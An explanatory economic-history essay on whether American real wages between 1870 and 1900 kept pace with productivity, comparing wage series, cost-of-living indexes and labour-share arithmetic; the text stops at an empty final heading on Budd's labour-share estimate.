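# Real Wages in the Second Industrial Revolution, 1870 to 1900, and Whether Productivity Gains Reach Average Workers

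## What was the Second Industrial Revolution, and what would it mean for workers to share in it?

The Second Industrial Revolution was a period of rapid industrial growth, from about 1870 to the First World War, based on steel, railways, electricity, chemicals and large factories. The first industrial revolution had centred on textiles, and in the United States it had transformed New England while most of the country stayed agricultural. The second reached every American region except the South. By 1913 the United States produced a third of the world's industrial output, more than Britain, France and Germany combined, according to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Second Industrial Revolution*. The years from the late 1870s to the late 1890s are also called the Gilded Age, after an 1873 satirical novel by Mark Twain and Charles Dudley Warner.

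### The setting

Railways tied scattered local markets into a national one. The country's track grew from 53,000 miles in 1870 to 258,000 in 1900, and manufacturers who could ship across the continent had reason to build on a scale that no single town would have supported. Andrew Carnegie founded his steel company during the depression that began in 1873 and came to control every stage from raw materials to distribution. John D. Rockefeller did much the same in oil. The chemical, machinery and packaged food industries grew alongside steel around the Great Lakes.

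Thomas Edison did not open his first generating station in Manhattan until 1882. Carter (2003), in *Labor Force*, an essay for a standard collection of American historical statistics, still describes electric power as a recent arrival in 1910. The typical large factory therefore ran on steam or water for most of the years between 1870 and 1900. Output per person nonetheless nearly doubled over the period, from $371 to $707 in 1920 prices, according to W. W. Norton's figures.

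The workforce changed along with the factories. Lebergott (1966), in *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*, estimated that farming's share of the labour force fell from 52.5 per cent in 1870 to 40.2 per cent in 1900. The number of people in farming rose from 6.8 to 11.7 million, but the rest of the economy grew faster. Manufacturing employment rose from about 2.5 to 5.9 million, but its share stayed at roughly a fifth because the labour force as a whole also more than doubled. Shops, wholesalers and railways accounted for much of the shift away from farming.

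Sources disagree even about when farmers stopped being a majority of workers. According to the textbook account, the Census Bureau found that most workers were outside farming by 1880, but Lebergott puts farming's share at 51.3 per cent in that year and 42.7 per cent in 1890. The gap probably arises because census clerks filed many farm labourers under "laborers, not elsewhere classified", as Carter explains, and Lebergott moved them back to agriculture. It matters more for the history of pay that two-thirds of Americans worked for wages by 1890, whereas earlier generations had hoped to own a farm, a business or a craft shop.

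Many of the new wage workers came from abroad. The country had about 50 million people in 1880, and over 6 million immigrants arrived by 1890. Growth was very uneven. Long slumps followed the financial panics of 1873 and 1893, and in each, millions of workers lost their jobs or had to accept lower pay. The "tramp", a man on the road looking for work, became a familiar figure. Prices fell for much of the period.

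People remember these decades in two different ways. Some remember that American workers earned more than their counterparts in Europe, that millions of Europeans crossed the Atlantic to join them, and that skilled iron and steel workers set their own output quotas through their union. Others remember the families in dark, airless New York tenements whom the journalist Jacob Riis photographed for *How the Other Half Lives* (1890), and the costume ball that a railway financier's daughter gave nearby in 1897, for which the Waldorf-Astoria Hotel was decorated as the palace of Versailles. Both memories are based on real events, and whether they conflict depends on which of several meanings one gives to workers sharing in growth.

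### Pay, prices and output

Money wages are a poor guide to what workers could buy in a period of falling prices. If a man earned $10 a week throughout while the prices of what he bought fell by a fifth, his pay would buy a quarter more by the end. The *real wage* accounts for this by dividing money pay by a cost-of-living index, which tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods, rent and services that a given group buys.

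His employer compares the man's pay with the price of the firm's product. Economists call money pay divided by that price the *product wage*. Suppose the man worked in a steel mill, and the price of steel fell by a third. The mill owner now had to sell 50 per cent more steel to cover the same $10, so the product wage rose by 50 per cent, while the real wage in this invented case rose by 25 per cent. The two can differ without anyone being cheated, because the prices of the bread, coal and lodging the worker buys need not fall as much as the price of steel.

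The distinction mattered in practice at the time. In *Three Wages and Two Prices*, Pencavel (2025) describes the "sliding scales" used in some American and British industries in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which were formulas that tied the money wage to the price of the product. A scale that followed the price exactly would have held the product wage constant, while the real wage would have depended on how steel or coal prices moved relative to food and rent. Actual scales usually limited how far the money wage could move.

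*Labour productivity* is output per worker, or per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. It is a poor measure of how hard people work, because a new furnace, a better shop-floor layout or a more skilled workforce can also raise it.

The *labour share* is the fraction of income that goes to people as payment for work. The rest goes mostly to the owners of capital and land, as profit, interest and rent. The definition is harder to apply to self-employed people, such as farmers and shopkeepers, than to employees, because their income pays for both their labour and their property. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* (2017) describes two ways to split this income. One is to assume that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector, and to count the rest as a return on their property. The other is to assume that their capital earns the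 same rate as capital in corporations, and to count the rest as pay.

A farmer might clear $500 a year on land and stock worth $4,000, in a district where a hired man earns $300 for the same hours. Under the first method, $300 of the farmer's income counts as pay. If corporations earn 6 per cent on their capital, the second method attributes $240 to the farm's land and stock and leaves $260 as pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the first method for its quarterly figures. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this gave the absurd result that the estimated pay of the self-employed exceeded their entire income, implying a negative return on their capital. The choice of method must matter more for estimates for 1890, when a third of Americans did not work for wages.

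### The labour share as pay over output

There is a simple link between these measures. Say that L workers receive total money pay C between them, and produce a quantity of output Y that sells at a price P. The money value of their output is P × Y, and so

labour share = C ÷ (P × Y).

Now divide the top and the bottom by the number of workers. C ÷ L is average money pay, which we can write W, and Y ÷ L is output per worker. Moving the price over to the pay side gives

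labour share = (W ÷ P) ÷ (Y ÷ L).

The first bracket is the product wage and the second is labour productivity. The labour share equals average pay divided by output per worker, provided both are adjusted with the same price index. Pencavel derives the same result with hours in place of workers, and warns against reading causes into it. The result is an identity, true by definition, so it cannot explain why pay rose or failed to rise.

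The number of workers cancels out when the labour share is calculated as average pay divided by output per worker. This matters for the nineteenth century because the census missed a good deal of women's paid and family work. By the standard figure, 19 per cent of women aged 15 to 64 were in the labour force in 1890. The economic historian Claudia Goldin, whose estimates Carter reports, raised this to about 25 per cent by adding boarding-house keepers, factory workers and unpaid family farm workers. An undercount of workers inflates average pay and output per worker in the same proportion, so the labour share is still correct provided that the totals for pay and output are sound.

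The condition about prices is stricter. If an economist divides pay by the cost of living and output by its own selling price, the ratio of the two equals the labour share multiplied by the ratio of output prices to consumer prices, so it shifts when those prices diverge. In American data for 1948 to 2019, Pencavel found that yearly changes in the labour share exactly matched the growth of the product wage minus the growth of productivity, with a correlation of 1. When the real wage replaced the product wage, the correlation fell to 0.78.

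The steelworker's real wage rose by 25 per cent and his product wage by 50 per cent. If output per worker at the mill also rose by 50 per cent, labour's share of the mill's income did not change. In that case, the difference between the rise in productivity and the smaller rise in his living standard went to the people who bought cheaper steel, and a critic who concluded that the owner had kept it would be wrong.

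Something similar happens on a larger scale in industries with very fast technical progress. A second article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, also from 2017, compared pay and productivity in 183 American industries between 1987 and 2015. In computer manufacturing, output per hour grew by 16 per cent a year. Hourly pay fell by 3.4 per cent a year when measured against consumer prices, but rose by 14 per cent a year when measured against the price of computers. Most of the gap between pay and productivity came from the difference between these two price measures, and a smaller part came from a fall in the labour share. In any comparison of wages and output for the 1870s or 1890s, a difference between price measures could also look like workers missing out on productivity gains, especially because prices were falling at different speeds.

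### Gaining, and keeping a share

In a simple example with one price index for everything, the average worker produces 100 and receives 60, so the labour share is 60 per cent and owners receive 40. Output per worker then rises by half, while pay may rise by half, by a quarter, or not at all.

| | Output per worker | Average pay | Left for owners | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
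| Pay up 50 per cent | 150 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Pay up 25 per cent | 150 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| Pay unchanged | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% |

If output per worker rises by half and pay does too, workers gain and keep their share. If pay stands still, they do neither. If pay rises by a quarter, workers can buy 25 per cent more than before, a real improvement, but their share of income falls from 60 to 50 per cent and the income left for owners rises by nearly 90 per cent. So a mill owner who says his men have never been better off and a union organiser who says they are getting a smaller share of what they make can both be right.

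Over a generation, even a small gap between productivity growth and pay growth can reduce workers' share of output while their pay rises. If output per worker grew by 1.5 per cent a year for thirty years and pay by 1 per cent, workers would end the period with about 35 per cent more to spend, but their share of output would have fallen from 60 per cent to just under 52. Evidence that workers gained is therefore not enough to show that they kept their share.

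The labour share can also rise while pay falls. Suppose a slump cuts output per worker from 100 to 80 and pay from 60 to 54. The labour share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent, even though everyone is poorer. A high labour share in the middle of the 1870s or the 1890s would therefore not show that workers were doing well.

### Whose pay?

All of this concerns averages, and there may be no worker who earns the average. If nine employees earn 50 each and their manager earns 150, average pay is 60. If the manager's salary then doubles to 300, average pay rises to 75, exactly as in the middle case above, but the other nine workers gain nothing. The labour share doesn't show how pay is divided among workers either, because it counts the pay of chief executives and low-wage workers alike. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges this limitation and suggests supplementing the labour share with separate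 data on wages and inequality.

Average pay can also understate workers' gains, and mass immigration makes this a serious possibility. Suppose ten workers each earn 60. They all get a 10 per cent rise, to 66, and five immigrants arrive who earned 20 in their old country and now earn 36. All fifteen are better off, but average pay has fallen from 60 to 56 because a larger share of the workers are low-paid. Conversely, when low-paid farmhands move to better-paid work in town, the average rises even if no job pays more than it used to. Both movements took place on a very large scale between 1870 and 1900, and a national average mixes them together. It also mixes an industrial North with a South whose labour market, on Carter's account, remained as distinct in 1910 as it had been on the eve of the Civil War.

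Workers' incomes also depended on how much work they could get. Most surviving pay records from the period give daily or hourly rates, which don't show how many days people worked. A labourer on $1.50 a day earns $450 in a year of 300 working days, but $300 if the mill shuts for four months and leaves only 200. If the mill reopens at the old rate, the wage series will show no change, even though the family has lost a third of its income.

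## How much did real wages rise between 1870 and 1900?

Real wages in American manufacturing rose by about two-thirds between 1870 and 1900, or 1.7 per cent a year. This estimate combines two studies for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Long (1960), in *Summary and Conclusions*, found that real daily wages rose 19 per cent in the 1870s and 25 per cent in the 1880s. Rees and Jacobs (1961), in *Real Wages*, found that average daily earnings rose 12 per cent in the next decade, from $1.58 in 1890 to $1.77 in 1900, in 1914 dollars. Several earlier economists had found much smaller gains, and almost none after 1890. The newer studies differ from the older ones mainly in how they measure prices, and most of the remaining doubt about the two-thirds figure also concerns prices.

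### Long's wages for 1860 to 1890

No agency regularly collected wage data in 1870. Clarence Long worked from payrolls that government investigators copied years later, and his *Introduction to "Wages and Earnings in the United States, 1860-1890"* (1960) describes how little had survived. Joseph Weeks, who ran the wage inquiry for the 1880 census, asked manufacturers for their past rates of pay in each occupation. More than 600 establishments sent data, but fewer than 70, in 18 industries, had figures Long could use for the whole period from 1860 to 1880. For the 1880s he used Bulletin 18 of the Department of Labor (1898), which lists wages for 14 occupations in twelve large cities, mostly from firms that had been in business continuously since 1870. He treated ten of these occupations, including blacksmiths, machinists and labourers, as manufacturing jobs and the other four as building trades.

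Bulletin 18's wage figures for 1870 to 1878 can mislead because the Department of Labor converted them into gold dollars, which were worth more than the paper dollars workers spent. Long therefore converted the figures back to paper.

To calculate a national average from these fragmentary records, Long first averaged the wages within each establishment, and then the establishments within each industry and state. He then weighted each industry and state by its number of workers in the census, as he explains in *The Course of Money Wages during 1860-1890* (1960). These weights prevent an industry from dominating the average just because many of its firms replied. However, they cannot correct the averages within establishments, because the Weeks returns give wage rates but not the number of workers paid each rate. In a shop with one patternmaker and forty labourers, the patternmaker's wage counts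 as much as the labourers' wage.

Long checked the Weeks data against two other sources. The Aldrich Report, which a Senate committee published in 1893, gave him payroll data for 49 manufacturing firms, all in New England and the Middle Atlantic states. Its data for the white lead industry come from a single firm with ten employees. The census provided average annual earnings every ten years. All three sources put the rise in money pay between 1860 and 1890 at 44 to 50 per cent, which is close agreement for such limited data. They agree less well on individual decades. In the Aldrich data, real daily wages rose by only 10 per cent in the 1870s, about half the increase in the Weeks data, and by 27 per cent in the 1880s.

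### Rees and Jacobs's earnings for 1890 to 1914

Albert Rees and Donald Jacobs (1961) used better data in *Money Wages* than earlier economists had. They took factories' annual wage payments and number of wage earners from the Census of Manufactures, and the number of days factories ran each year from state labour bureaus, chiefly those of Massachusetts, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania. They divided annual earnings by days of operation to get daily earnings, then by normal daily hours to get hourly earnings. They also used the state reports to fill in the years between censuses. In boots and shoes in 1899, the state reports covered 803 establishments and about half of the industry's workers, whereas the federal payroll sample that earlier economists relied on covered 37 establishments and 1 per cent of workers.

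The result measures earnings, which can change differently from wage rates. It includes women, children and unskilled workers in the proportions that factories employed them, and it rises when pieceworkers produce more at the same rate per piece.

### Joining the two

Suppose a day's pay bought $1.00 worth of goods in 1870. Applying each decade's growth in turn gives

1.00 × 1.19 = 1.19 in 1880,

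1.19 × 1.25 = 1.49 in 1890,

1.49 × 1.12 = 1.67 in 1900.

The thirtieth root of 1.67 is about 1.017, hence 1.7 per cent a year.

The two series disagree on how much workers earned in 1890, but this does not affect the calculation, which multiplies growth rates. Bulletin 18 gives a higher average, $1.93 a day, because it records mostly skilled men in big cities. Rees and Jacobs's figure works out to about $1.44 in 1890 dollars. Long adjusted his data to two much larger surveys and put the true level at slightly over $1.50. The calculation does assume that pay grew at the same rate for Long's workers as for factory workers in general. If machinists' wages rose faster than those of women and children in the mills, Long's figures overstate the average gain. He thought that the pay gaps between skill levels and between the sexes may have widened slightly between 1860 and 1890, which suggests a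 modest overstatement. His data also come from firms that survived long enough to leave twenty years of unbroken records, and we don't know how fast pay grew at firms that failed.

Part of the gain came from workers moving to better-paid industries. Long estimated that moves out of low-paying trades such as cotton and wool and into iron, steel and machinery accounted for perhaps a fifth of the increase between 1860 and 1890. If the same fraction holds for 1870 to 1890, pay within a typical industry rose by about 39 per cent in those twenty years instead of 49, and the thirty-year gain shrinks to about 56 per cent. Rees and Jacobs found that holding the mix of industries constant made no difference in the period they studied. Whether to remove this effect depends on the question, since a weaver's son who took a job in a rolling mill was better off.

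Starting in 1870 also makes wage growth look slightly faster. Prices rose faster than wages during the Civil War, and in 1864 real wages were less than three-quarters of their 1860 level. By 1870 they had recovered to only 3 to 7 per cent above that level, so some of the later growth may have made up for progress that the war had delayed. The same method gives growth of about 1.4 per cent a year from 1860 to 1900.

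### How much came from falling prices

Money wages hardly rose between 1870 and 1900. The table below splits each decade's real wage gain into the change in money wages and the change in prices. Prices up to 1890 come from the cost-of-living index Long (1960) assembled in *The Buying Power of Wages and Earnings*, and those for the 1890s come from Rees and Jacobs.

| | Money pay per day | Cost of living | Real pay per day |
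|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1880 | −8% | −22% | +19% |
| 1880–1890 | +12% | −11% | +25% |
| 1890–1900 | +3% | −8% | +12% |
| 1870–1900 | +6% | −36% | +67% |

The columns do not multiply out exactly because of rounding. The cost of living fell 36 per cent, so a dollar bought 56 per cent more in 1900 than in 1870. Measured on a logarithmic scale, so that the two parts add up to the total, falling prices account for nearly nine-tenths of the gain in real wages and higher money pay for the rest.

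The balance between higher pay and cheaper goods differed from decade to decade. In the Weeks data, average pay fell from $1.92 a day in 1870 to $1.77 in 1880, but the lower pay bought about 18 per cent more. Money wages dropped after the panic of 1873, but prices dropped faster, so in the Aldrich data real wages fell in only one year of the slump, by 5 per cent in 1877. In the 1880s, higher pay and cheaper goods contributed about equally to the rise in real wages. The gains came mostly from cheaper goods until 1884 and mostly from higher pay after 1886. People at the time had good reason to disagree about whether wages were rising, since employers announced wage cuts all at once, while the prices of flour and cloth fell a few cents at a time.

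Dividing the rise in real wages between falling prices and rising money wages is arithmetic, and it doesn't show that deflation made workers richer. If prices had held steady, employers who were selling more goods per worker might have raised money wages instead, and real wages could have ended up about the same.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why real wages grew slowly in the 1890s. Both the 1870s and the 1890s contained long depressions, and employers cut money pay more deeply in the 1870s, but prices fell by 22 per cent in that decade and by only 8 per cent in the 1890s. According to the yearly figures in Rees and Jacobs's *Introduction and Summary* (1961), hourly money pay fell by 9 per cent between 1893 and 1898, from 15.1 to 13.7 cents, while the cost of living fell by 8 per cent, leaving real hourly pay about 1 per cent lower. Nearly all of the decade's progress came either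 before the panic of 1893, when real hourly pay rose by 6 per cent in three years, or after 1898, when it rose by 8 per cent in two.

The depression affected trades differently. By 1900, real hourly earnings were 16 per cent above their 1893 level in iron and steel but still 4 per cent below it in boots and shoes.

### Douglas, Rees and the price of living

Until 1961 most economists who had studied the question believed that American real wages had stopped growing around 1890. Rees and Jacobs (1961), in *The Background for the Study*, trace the idea to I. M. Rubinow, who concluded in 1914 that workers had lost 10 to 15 per cent of their earning power over 25 years. Rubinow measured the cost of living by the prices of fifteen foods. In 1925 Alvin Hansen added wholesale prices for clothing, fuel and furnishings, and found no trend in real weekly pay. Paul Douglas made the most thorough estimate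 in *Real Wages in the United States, 1890–1926* (1930). He found that real hourly earnings in manufacturing rose by 8 per cent between 1890 and 1914, all of it by 1894.

Economists then proposed three causes: the end of free land in the West, mass immigration, and profits that grew because wages lagged behind prices. Rees and Jacobs suspected that their predecessors "were seeking to explain something that never happened". One reason was that output per worker had kept growing. Douglas's figures also implied that workers had behaved oddly. The normal working week fell from 60 hours in 1890 to about 55 in 1914 while real weekly pay fell by 1 per cent, so workers would have taken their entire gain as leisure and then given up some consumption for a little more leisure.

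Using their own data, Rees and Jacobs found that real hourly earnings rose by 40 per cent between 1890 and 1914. (Their summary chapter gives 37 per cent, and the dollar figures they print work out at 39.) They also found that Douglas had given union pay scales nearly a third of the weight in his wage average, although unions had organised only about 12 per cent of manufacturing workers in 1910. In newspaper printing, the union scale was 61 cents an hour in 1914, while a payroll survey found average earnings of 38 cents. This mistake made Douglas's wages too high in every year and had little effect on their growth. On the published figures, about three-quarters of the gap between his 8 per cent and their 40 per cent comes from the price indexes. The cost of living rose by a third between 1890 and 1914 in Douglas's index and by a tenth in Rees and Jacobs's.

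Douglas had no data on rents or on services such as medical care, insurance and tram fares, which together made up nearly a third of a working family's budget. He assumed that their prices moved like the average of everything else. Food, whose price had risen by 39 per cent, therefore carried 63 per cent of the weight in his index, although families spent only about 43 per cent of their money on it. For clothing and furniture he used wholesale prices, with an adjustment based on food prices. His clothing prices included those of raw silk, scoured wool and leather, which few families bought.

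Rees and Jacobs (1961), in *The Cost-of-Living Index*, replaced most of this. They collected rents from newspaper advertisements in six cities for flats and houses of the sizes workers lived in, generally using the last Sundays of April and September, just before the traditional moving days. For clothing and furniture they used the mail-order catalogues of Sears, Roebuck and Montgomery Ward. They picked 36 articles of clothing and 19 of furniture from the 1918 catalogue and traced their prices back year by year, substituting a similar article when one disappeared. Gas companies supplied their old rates. Rees and Jacobs could not improve on Douglas's food prices and kept them, but cut the weight of food to 44 per cent.

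They credited the largest part of the difference to including rent and giving food less weight, but by their own figures the new prices for clothing, furnishings and fuel account for more of it. The cost of living in 1890 is 75 per cent of its 1914 level in Douglas's original index and 91 per cent in theirs. Combining their new prices with Douglas's weights, which put 63 per cent on food and nothing on rent, gives 88 per cent. Changing the weights therefore accounts for about 3 of the 16 points, and the new prices account for the rest.

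The mail-order catalogues are thus central to the dispute. Their clothing prices fell by about a quarter between 1890 and 1914 and their furnishings prices by nearly a fifth, while wholesale prices rose by about 4 per cent for clothing and by more than a third for furnishings. Rees and Jacobs could not attribute the difference to shrinking retail margins, because the margins of department stores and furniture shops had grown. Part of the explanation was that the wholesale furnishings index consisted largely of glassware, crockery, cutlery and wooden pails, while the catalogues offered stoves, sewing machines and mattresses, whose prices reflected improvements in manufacturing. The starting year also mattered, because a statistician who works backwards from the goods of 1918 will include new products while they are getting cheaper, whereas one who works forwards from the goods of 1890 will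 keep old products as they go out of use.

These points do not explain everything, because wholesale and retail prices also diverged for similar articles of clothing. Rees and Jacobs admitted that they did not fully understand the pattern and that their clothing and furniture prices might be biased downwards. They also had reason to suspect upward bias elsewhere. For instance, they could not adjust rents for better housing. In Boston, 26 per cent of tenants had a bathroom in 1891, compared with 55 per cent of working-class families surveyed in 1918. They could not say whether the index as a whole was more likely to be too high or too low.

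The choice between Douglas and Rees matters less before 1900 than their famous dispute suggests. Douglas's real weekly earnings rose by 5 per cent in the 1890s, against 12 per cent for Rees and Jacobs's daily earnings. Using the lower figure reduces the thirty-year gain from 67 to about 56 per cent. The two series diverge mainly after 1900. By 1914 Douglas's had fallen by about 6 per cent and Rees and Jacobs's had risen by 15 per cent. Some caution about the catalogue prices is still warranted before 1900, because cheaper clothing accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in Rees and Jacobs's cost of living during the 1890s.

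### An older index for 1870 to 1890

A similar disagreement over the previous twenty years has a larger effect. Before Long, economists usually measured living costs with Wesley Mitchell's index for 1860 to 1880 and W. R. Burgess's index, which covered only ten foods, for the 1880s. By these indexes, prices fell 21 per cent between 1870 and 1890. Long used a new index by Ethel Hoover of the Bureau of Labor Statistics up to 1880 and his own for the 1880s, and found a fall of 30 per cent. With the older indexes, his manufacturing wages would have risen by 29 per cent in real terms over the twenty years, rather than by nearly half.

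Hoover and Mitchell both used the retail prices in the Weeks Report, so Long could work out why they disagreed. Mitchell had turned each town's price into a percentage of its 1860 level and then averaged the percentages. In Long's example, the price of butter rises from 20 to 29 cents in Philadelphia and falls from 30 to 20 cents in Lawrence, Indiana. The average price falls from 25 to 24.5 cents, a drop of 2 per cent, but the percentages are 145 and 67, which average 106, an apparent rise of 6 per cent. Towns where goods had been unusually cheap in 1860 therefore pushed Mitchell's index up. The worst case was Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where some prices had risen by hundreds of per cent. Hoover avoided this by averaging actual prices, and she also used far more towns.

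Hoover's index is therefore clearly better for the 1870s. The evidence for the 1880s is much weaker. Long relied on prices from a few shops in New York, Brooklyn and Pennsylvania, prices paid by Vermont farmers, rents in just three cities, and newspaper prices that his son looked up in the Library of Congress. He thought it was probably impossible to tell how accurate the resulting index was, but he had no doubt that it was better than one based on only ten foods.

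### The range of estimates

The table compares the main series. Besides the studies above, it includes Roland Falkner's original analysis of the Aldrich Report from 1893 and a 1950 study of five countries by E. H. Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins.

| Series | Workers | Prices used | Years | Real gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, Weeks and Bulletin 18 | Manufacturing, daily wages | Hoover and Long, retail | 1870–1890 | 50% | 2.0% |
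| Long, Aldrich | Manufacturing in the East, daily wages | Hoover and Long, retail | 1870–1890 | 40% | 1.7% |
| Long, census | Manufacturing, annual earnings | Hoover and Long, retail | 1870–1890 | 62% | 2.5% |
| Long, Bulletin 18 | Four skilled building trades | Hoover and Long, retail | 1870–1890 | 41% | 1.7% |
| Long, Aldrich | Building in the East | Hoover and Long, retail | 1870–1890 | 27% | 1.2% |
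| Falkner | Mixed industries in the East | Wholesale | 1870–1890 | 55% | 2.2% |
| Hansen | Mixed industries in the East | Wholesale | 1870–1890 | 34% | 1.5% |
| Phelps Brown and Hopkins | Mixed industries in the East | Mitchell, then older food and rent series | 1870–1890 | 16% | 0.7% |
| Rees and Jacobs | Manufacturing, daily earnings | Rees and Jacobs, mostly retail | 1890–1900 | 12% | 1.1% |
| Douglas | Manufacturing, full-time weekly earnings | Douglas, no rents | 1890–1900 | 5% | 0.5% |

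Annual earnings show the largest rise partly because factory hands probably worked fewer days than usual in the year before the 1870 census, which made the starting point low. Phelps Brown and Hopkins found the smallest rise. They took money wages from the Aldrich Report, as Long did in his second series, but their real gain was smaller because of the prices they used. These came from Mitchell's index and then, for the 1880s, from a series that included rents from the Russell Sage Foundation. Those rents do not change between 1880 and 1894, and Rees and Jacobs could find no information about their origin.

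Later scholars have concentrated on building longer series of money pay. MeasuringWorth's online database, *Annual Wages in the United States*, has one series for unskilled labourers from 1774 to 1940 and another for production workers in manufacturing from 1790 to the present. The first draws on work by Paul David and Peter Solar, which MeasuringWorth has extended beyond 1973. Lawrence Officer built the second, and in *Characteristics of the Production-Worker Compensation Series* he stresses that it counts benefits as well as wages. This makes no difference before 1900 because he set benefits at zero until then, as he explains in *Compensation of Manufacturing Workers* (2009). Both series are in money terms, so calculating real wages from them requires a price index, and for these decades the choice of index can matter more than the choice of wage series.

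A fair range for the rise in factory workers' real wages between 1870 and 1900 is 47 to 67 per cent, or 1.3 to 1.7 per cent a year. Long's preferred wages and Rees and Jacobs's earnings give the 67 per cent figure. Replacing the wages from Weeks and Bulletin 18 with the Aldrich wages lowers the gain to 57 per cent, and also replacing Rees and Jacobs's figure for the 1890s with Douglas's lowers it to 47 per cent. The upper half of the range is more likely, because the 47 per cent figure relies on a price index without rents and on wages from the East alone. Even the Mitchell and Burgess prices, followed by Douglas's figure for the 1890s, give a gain of about 36 per cent. All of these estimates are for factory workers, about a fifth of the labour force, and the daily figures measure what they earned when the factory was open.

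## Did wages keep pace with output per worker?

Between 1870 and 1900, American wages rose about as fast as output per worker in the economy as a whole. Labour's share of income was close to 60 per cent in both years, though it seems to have been higher around 1890. In manufacturing, output per worker probably grew faster than pay.

Long found the closest match between wages and output per worker, comparing factory workers' real daily wages with real output per worker in manufacturing, mining, construction and farming combined. Output per worker rose 21 per cent in the 1870s and 27 per cent in the 1880s, while wages rose 19 and 25 per cent. Over the twenty years, output per worker grew by 54 per cent and wages by 49 per cent, a difference smaller than the likely error in either figure.

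Rees and Jacobs found a much wider gap for a later period. From 1889 to 1913, real hourly earnings in manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year and output per hour of production work by 2.1 per cent. Over 24 years, those rates compound to increases of 36 per cent in earnings and 65 per cent in output per hour. They inferred that wage earners' share of manufacturing output had fallen.

### Why the two comparisons differ

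Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of sector, since Long used output from four sectors and Rees and Jacobs used factory output alone. Long also measured value added per worker in manufacturing, which is roughly a factory's sales minus the cost of its materials, divided by its number of workers. This grew much faster than daily wages in the 1880s. Between 1860 and 1890 the two rose by similar amounts, about 50 per cent, but only because value added per worker had fallen during the 1860s.

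Wages in a sector need not follow that sector's productivity. A rolling mill competed for labourers with farms, mines and building sites, so it had to pay roughly what these men could earn elsewhere, however much its own output per man had grown. Factory wages could therefore keep pace with productivity across the economy while lagging behind productivity in factories.

Rees and Jacobs's comparison also uses different prices for wages and output. They adjusted earnings for the cost of living, but the labour share depends on the product wage, which is earnings adjusted for the price of the goods that workers make. If factory goods became cheaper relative to food and rent, the product wage rose faster than 1.3 per cent a year and the labour share fell less than the comparison suggests. The size of this effect is hard to check. Pencavel (2024), in *Accounting for the Growth of Real Wages of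 U.S. Manufacturing Production Workers*, did not attempt to calculate the product wage for his full period, which begins in 1898, because he found no satisfactory index of manufacturers' prices before 1986. Prices cannot be the whole explanation, however, because a study by the economist Robert Solow, which Rees and Jacobs cite, measured wage earners' share of value added directly and also found a decline.

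Some of that lost share may have gone to other employees. The comparison covers only production workers, and *The Tale of Two Traverses* (David 2004) describes how mass production increased the need for clerks and managers. A firm that hires an engineer to rearrange its machines will get more output per hour of production work, and some of the extra income will go to the engineer.

Rees and Jacobs themselves pointed to capital. Factories were using more machinery and buildings for each unit of output, and someone had to be paid for providing them. David quotes an estimate that capital per dollar of value added in manufacturing and mining rose by 81 per cent between 1870 and 1900, after adjusting for prices. The effect on income shares depends on the rate of return, because

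owners' share = return on capital × capital per dollar of output.

Suppose a mill has $200 of capital for every $100 of value added, and its owners earn a 20 per cent return, or $40. If capital rises by 81 per cent to $362 for the same value added, a 20 per cent return would give the owners $72. The return would have to fall to 11 per cent to keep their income at $40. If it settled between 11 and 20 per cent, owners would earn less on each dollar invested but take a larger share of income. Rees and Jacobs thought a larger share might have been necessary to keep capital flowing into manufacturing, though they acknowledged other possible interpretations.

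They also compared wages with a broader measure of productivity, output per combined unit of labour and capital in the private economy. This measure grew by 1.3 per cent a year, the same rate as real hourly earnings. On this reading, pay rose in line with overall efficiency, and the additional output per hour in factories came from using more capital.

The size of the gap also depends on the dates. By Rees and Jacobs's yearly figures, real hourly earnings grew by 1.5 per cent a year between 1890 and 1913, so starting in 1890 rather than 1889 makes wage growth look noticeably faster. David reports a newer estimate that output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.5 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, the same rate as real hourly earnings in Rees and Jacobs's figures for those years. The newer productivity series measures output and hours differently, so it does not refute the older one, but it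 makes a large and steady gap less certain.

Pencavel found almost no connection between annual changes in wages and productivity in American manufacturing over the period 1898 to 2019 as a whole. A close match within one decade, such as the one Long found for the 1880s, is therefore weaker evidence that wages kept pace with productivity than a match over thirty years.

### Output per head and output per worker

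National output per head nearly doubled between 1870 and 1900, while real factory wages rose by about two-thirds. Output per head also rises when a larger share of the population works, so the gap alone does not show that employers kept the difference. In a family of five with one earner on $500 a year, income per head is $100. If a daughter takes a job at $250, income per head rises to $150, although nobody got a raise.

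Long found that the national labour force grew by 120 per cent between 1860 and 1890, while the population doubled and the number of people of working age rose by 112 per cent. In their chapter of Engerman and Gallman's *The Cambridge Economic History of the United States* (2000), Moses Abramovitz and Paul David estimate that national output grew by 4.0 per cent a year between about 1855 and 1890, and output per head by 1.55 per cent. Long's figures show the labour force growing by about 2.7 per cent a year from 1860, which implies that output per worker grew by roughly 1.3 per cent a year. He found that real wages grew by 1.4 per cent a year. Wages thus appear to have fallen behind output per head, but not output per worker.

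The same calculation is possible for 1870 to 1900. Budd (1960), in *Factor Shares, 1850-1910*, used the census to put the labour force at 12.9 million in 1870 and 29.1 million in 1900. The population grew from about 39 to 76 million, so the proportion who worked rose from 33.1 to 38.3 per cent. Dividing W. W. Norton's figures for output per head by these proportions gives output per worker, in 1920 prices:

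$371 ÷ 0.331 = about $1,120 in 1870,

$707 ÷ 0.383 = about $1,850 in 1900.

Output per worker therefore rose by about 65 per cent, or 1.7 per cent a year, almost exactly as fast as real factory wages on the preferred estimate. The close match is partly luck, because both figures are uncertain. Simon Kuznets, who produced the standard estimates of national output for this period, thought his figure for 1870 might be as much as 10 per cent too low. If the $371 is too low by the same proportion, output per worker rose by only 50 per cent. Estimates of the rise in real wages also vary, from 47 to 67 per cent, so one can say only that the two grew at similar rates.

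Movement between sectors also complicates the comparison. Budd calculated that average money earnings in the private economy rose by 40 per cent between the decades 1869–78 and 1904–13, from $351 to $493 a year. Earnings rose by 19 per cent in industry and 25 per cent in farming. Half of the overall increase came from people leaving farms for better-paid work. National output per worker includes a similar gain, which a series of factory wages leaves out.

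### Budd's estimate of the labour share

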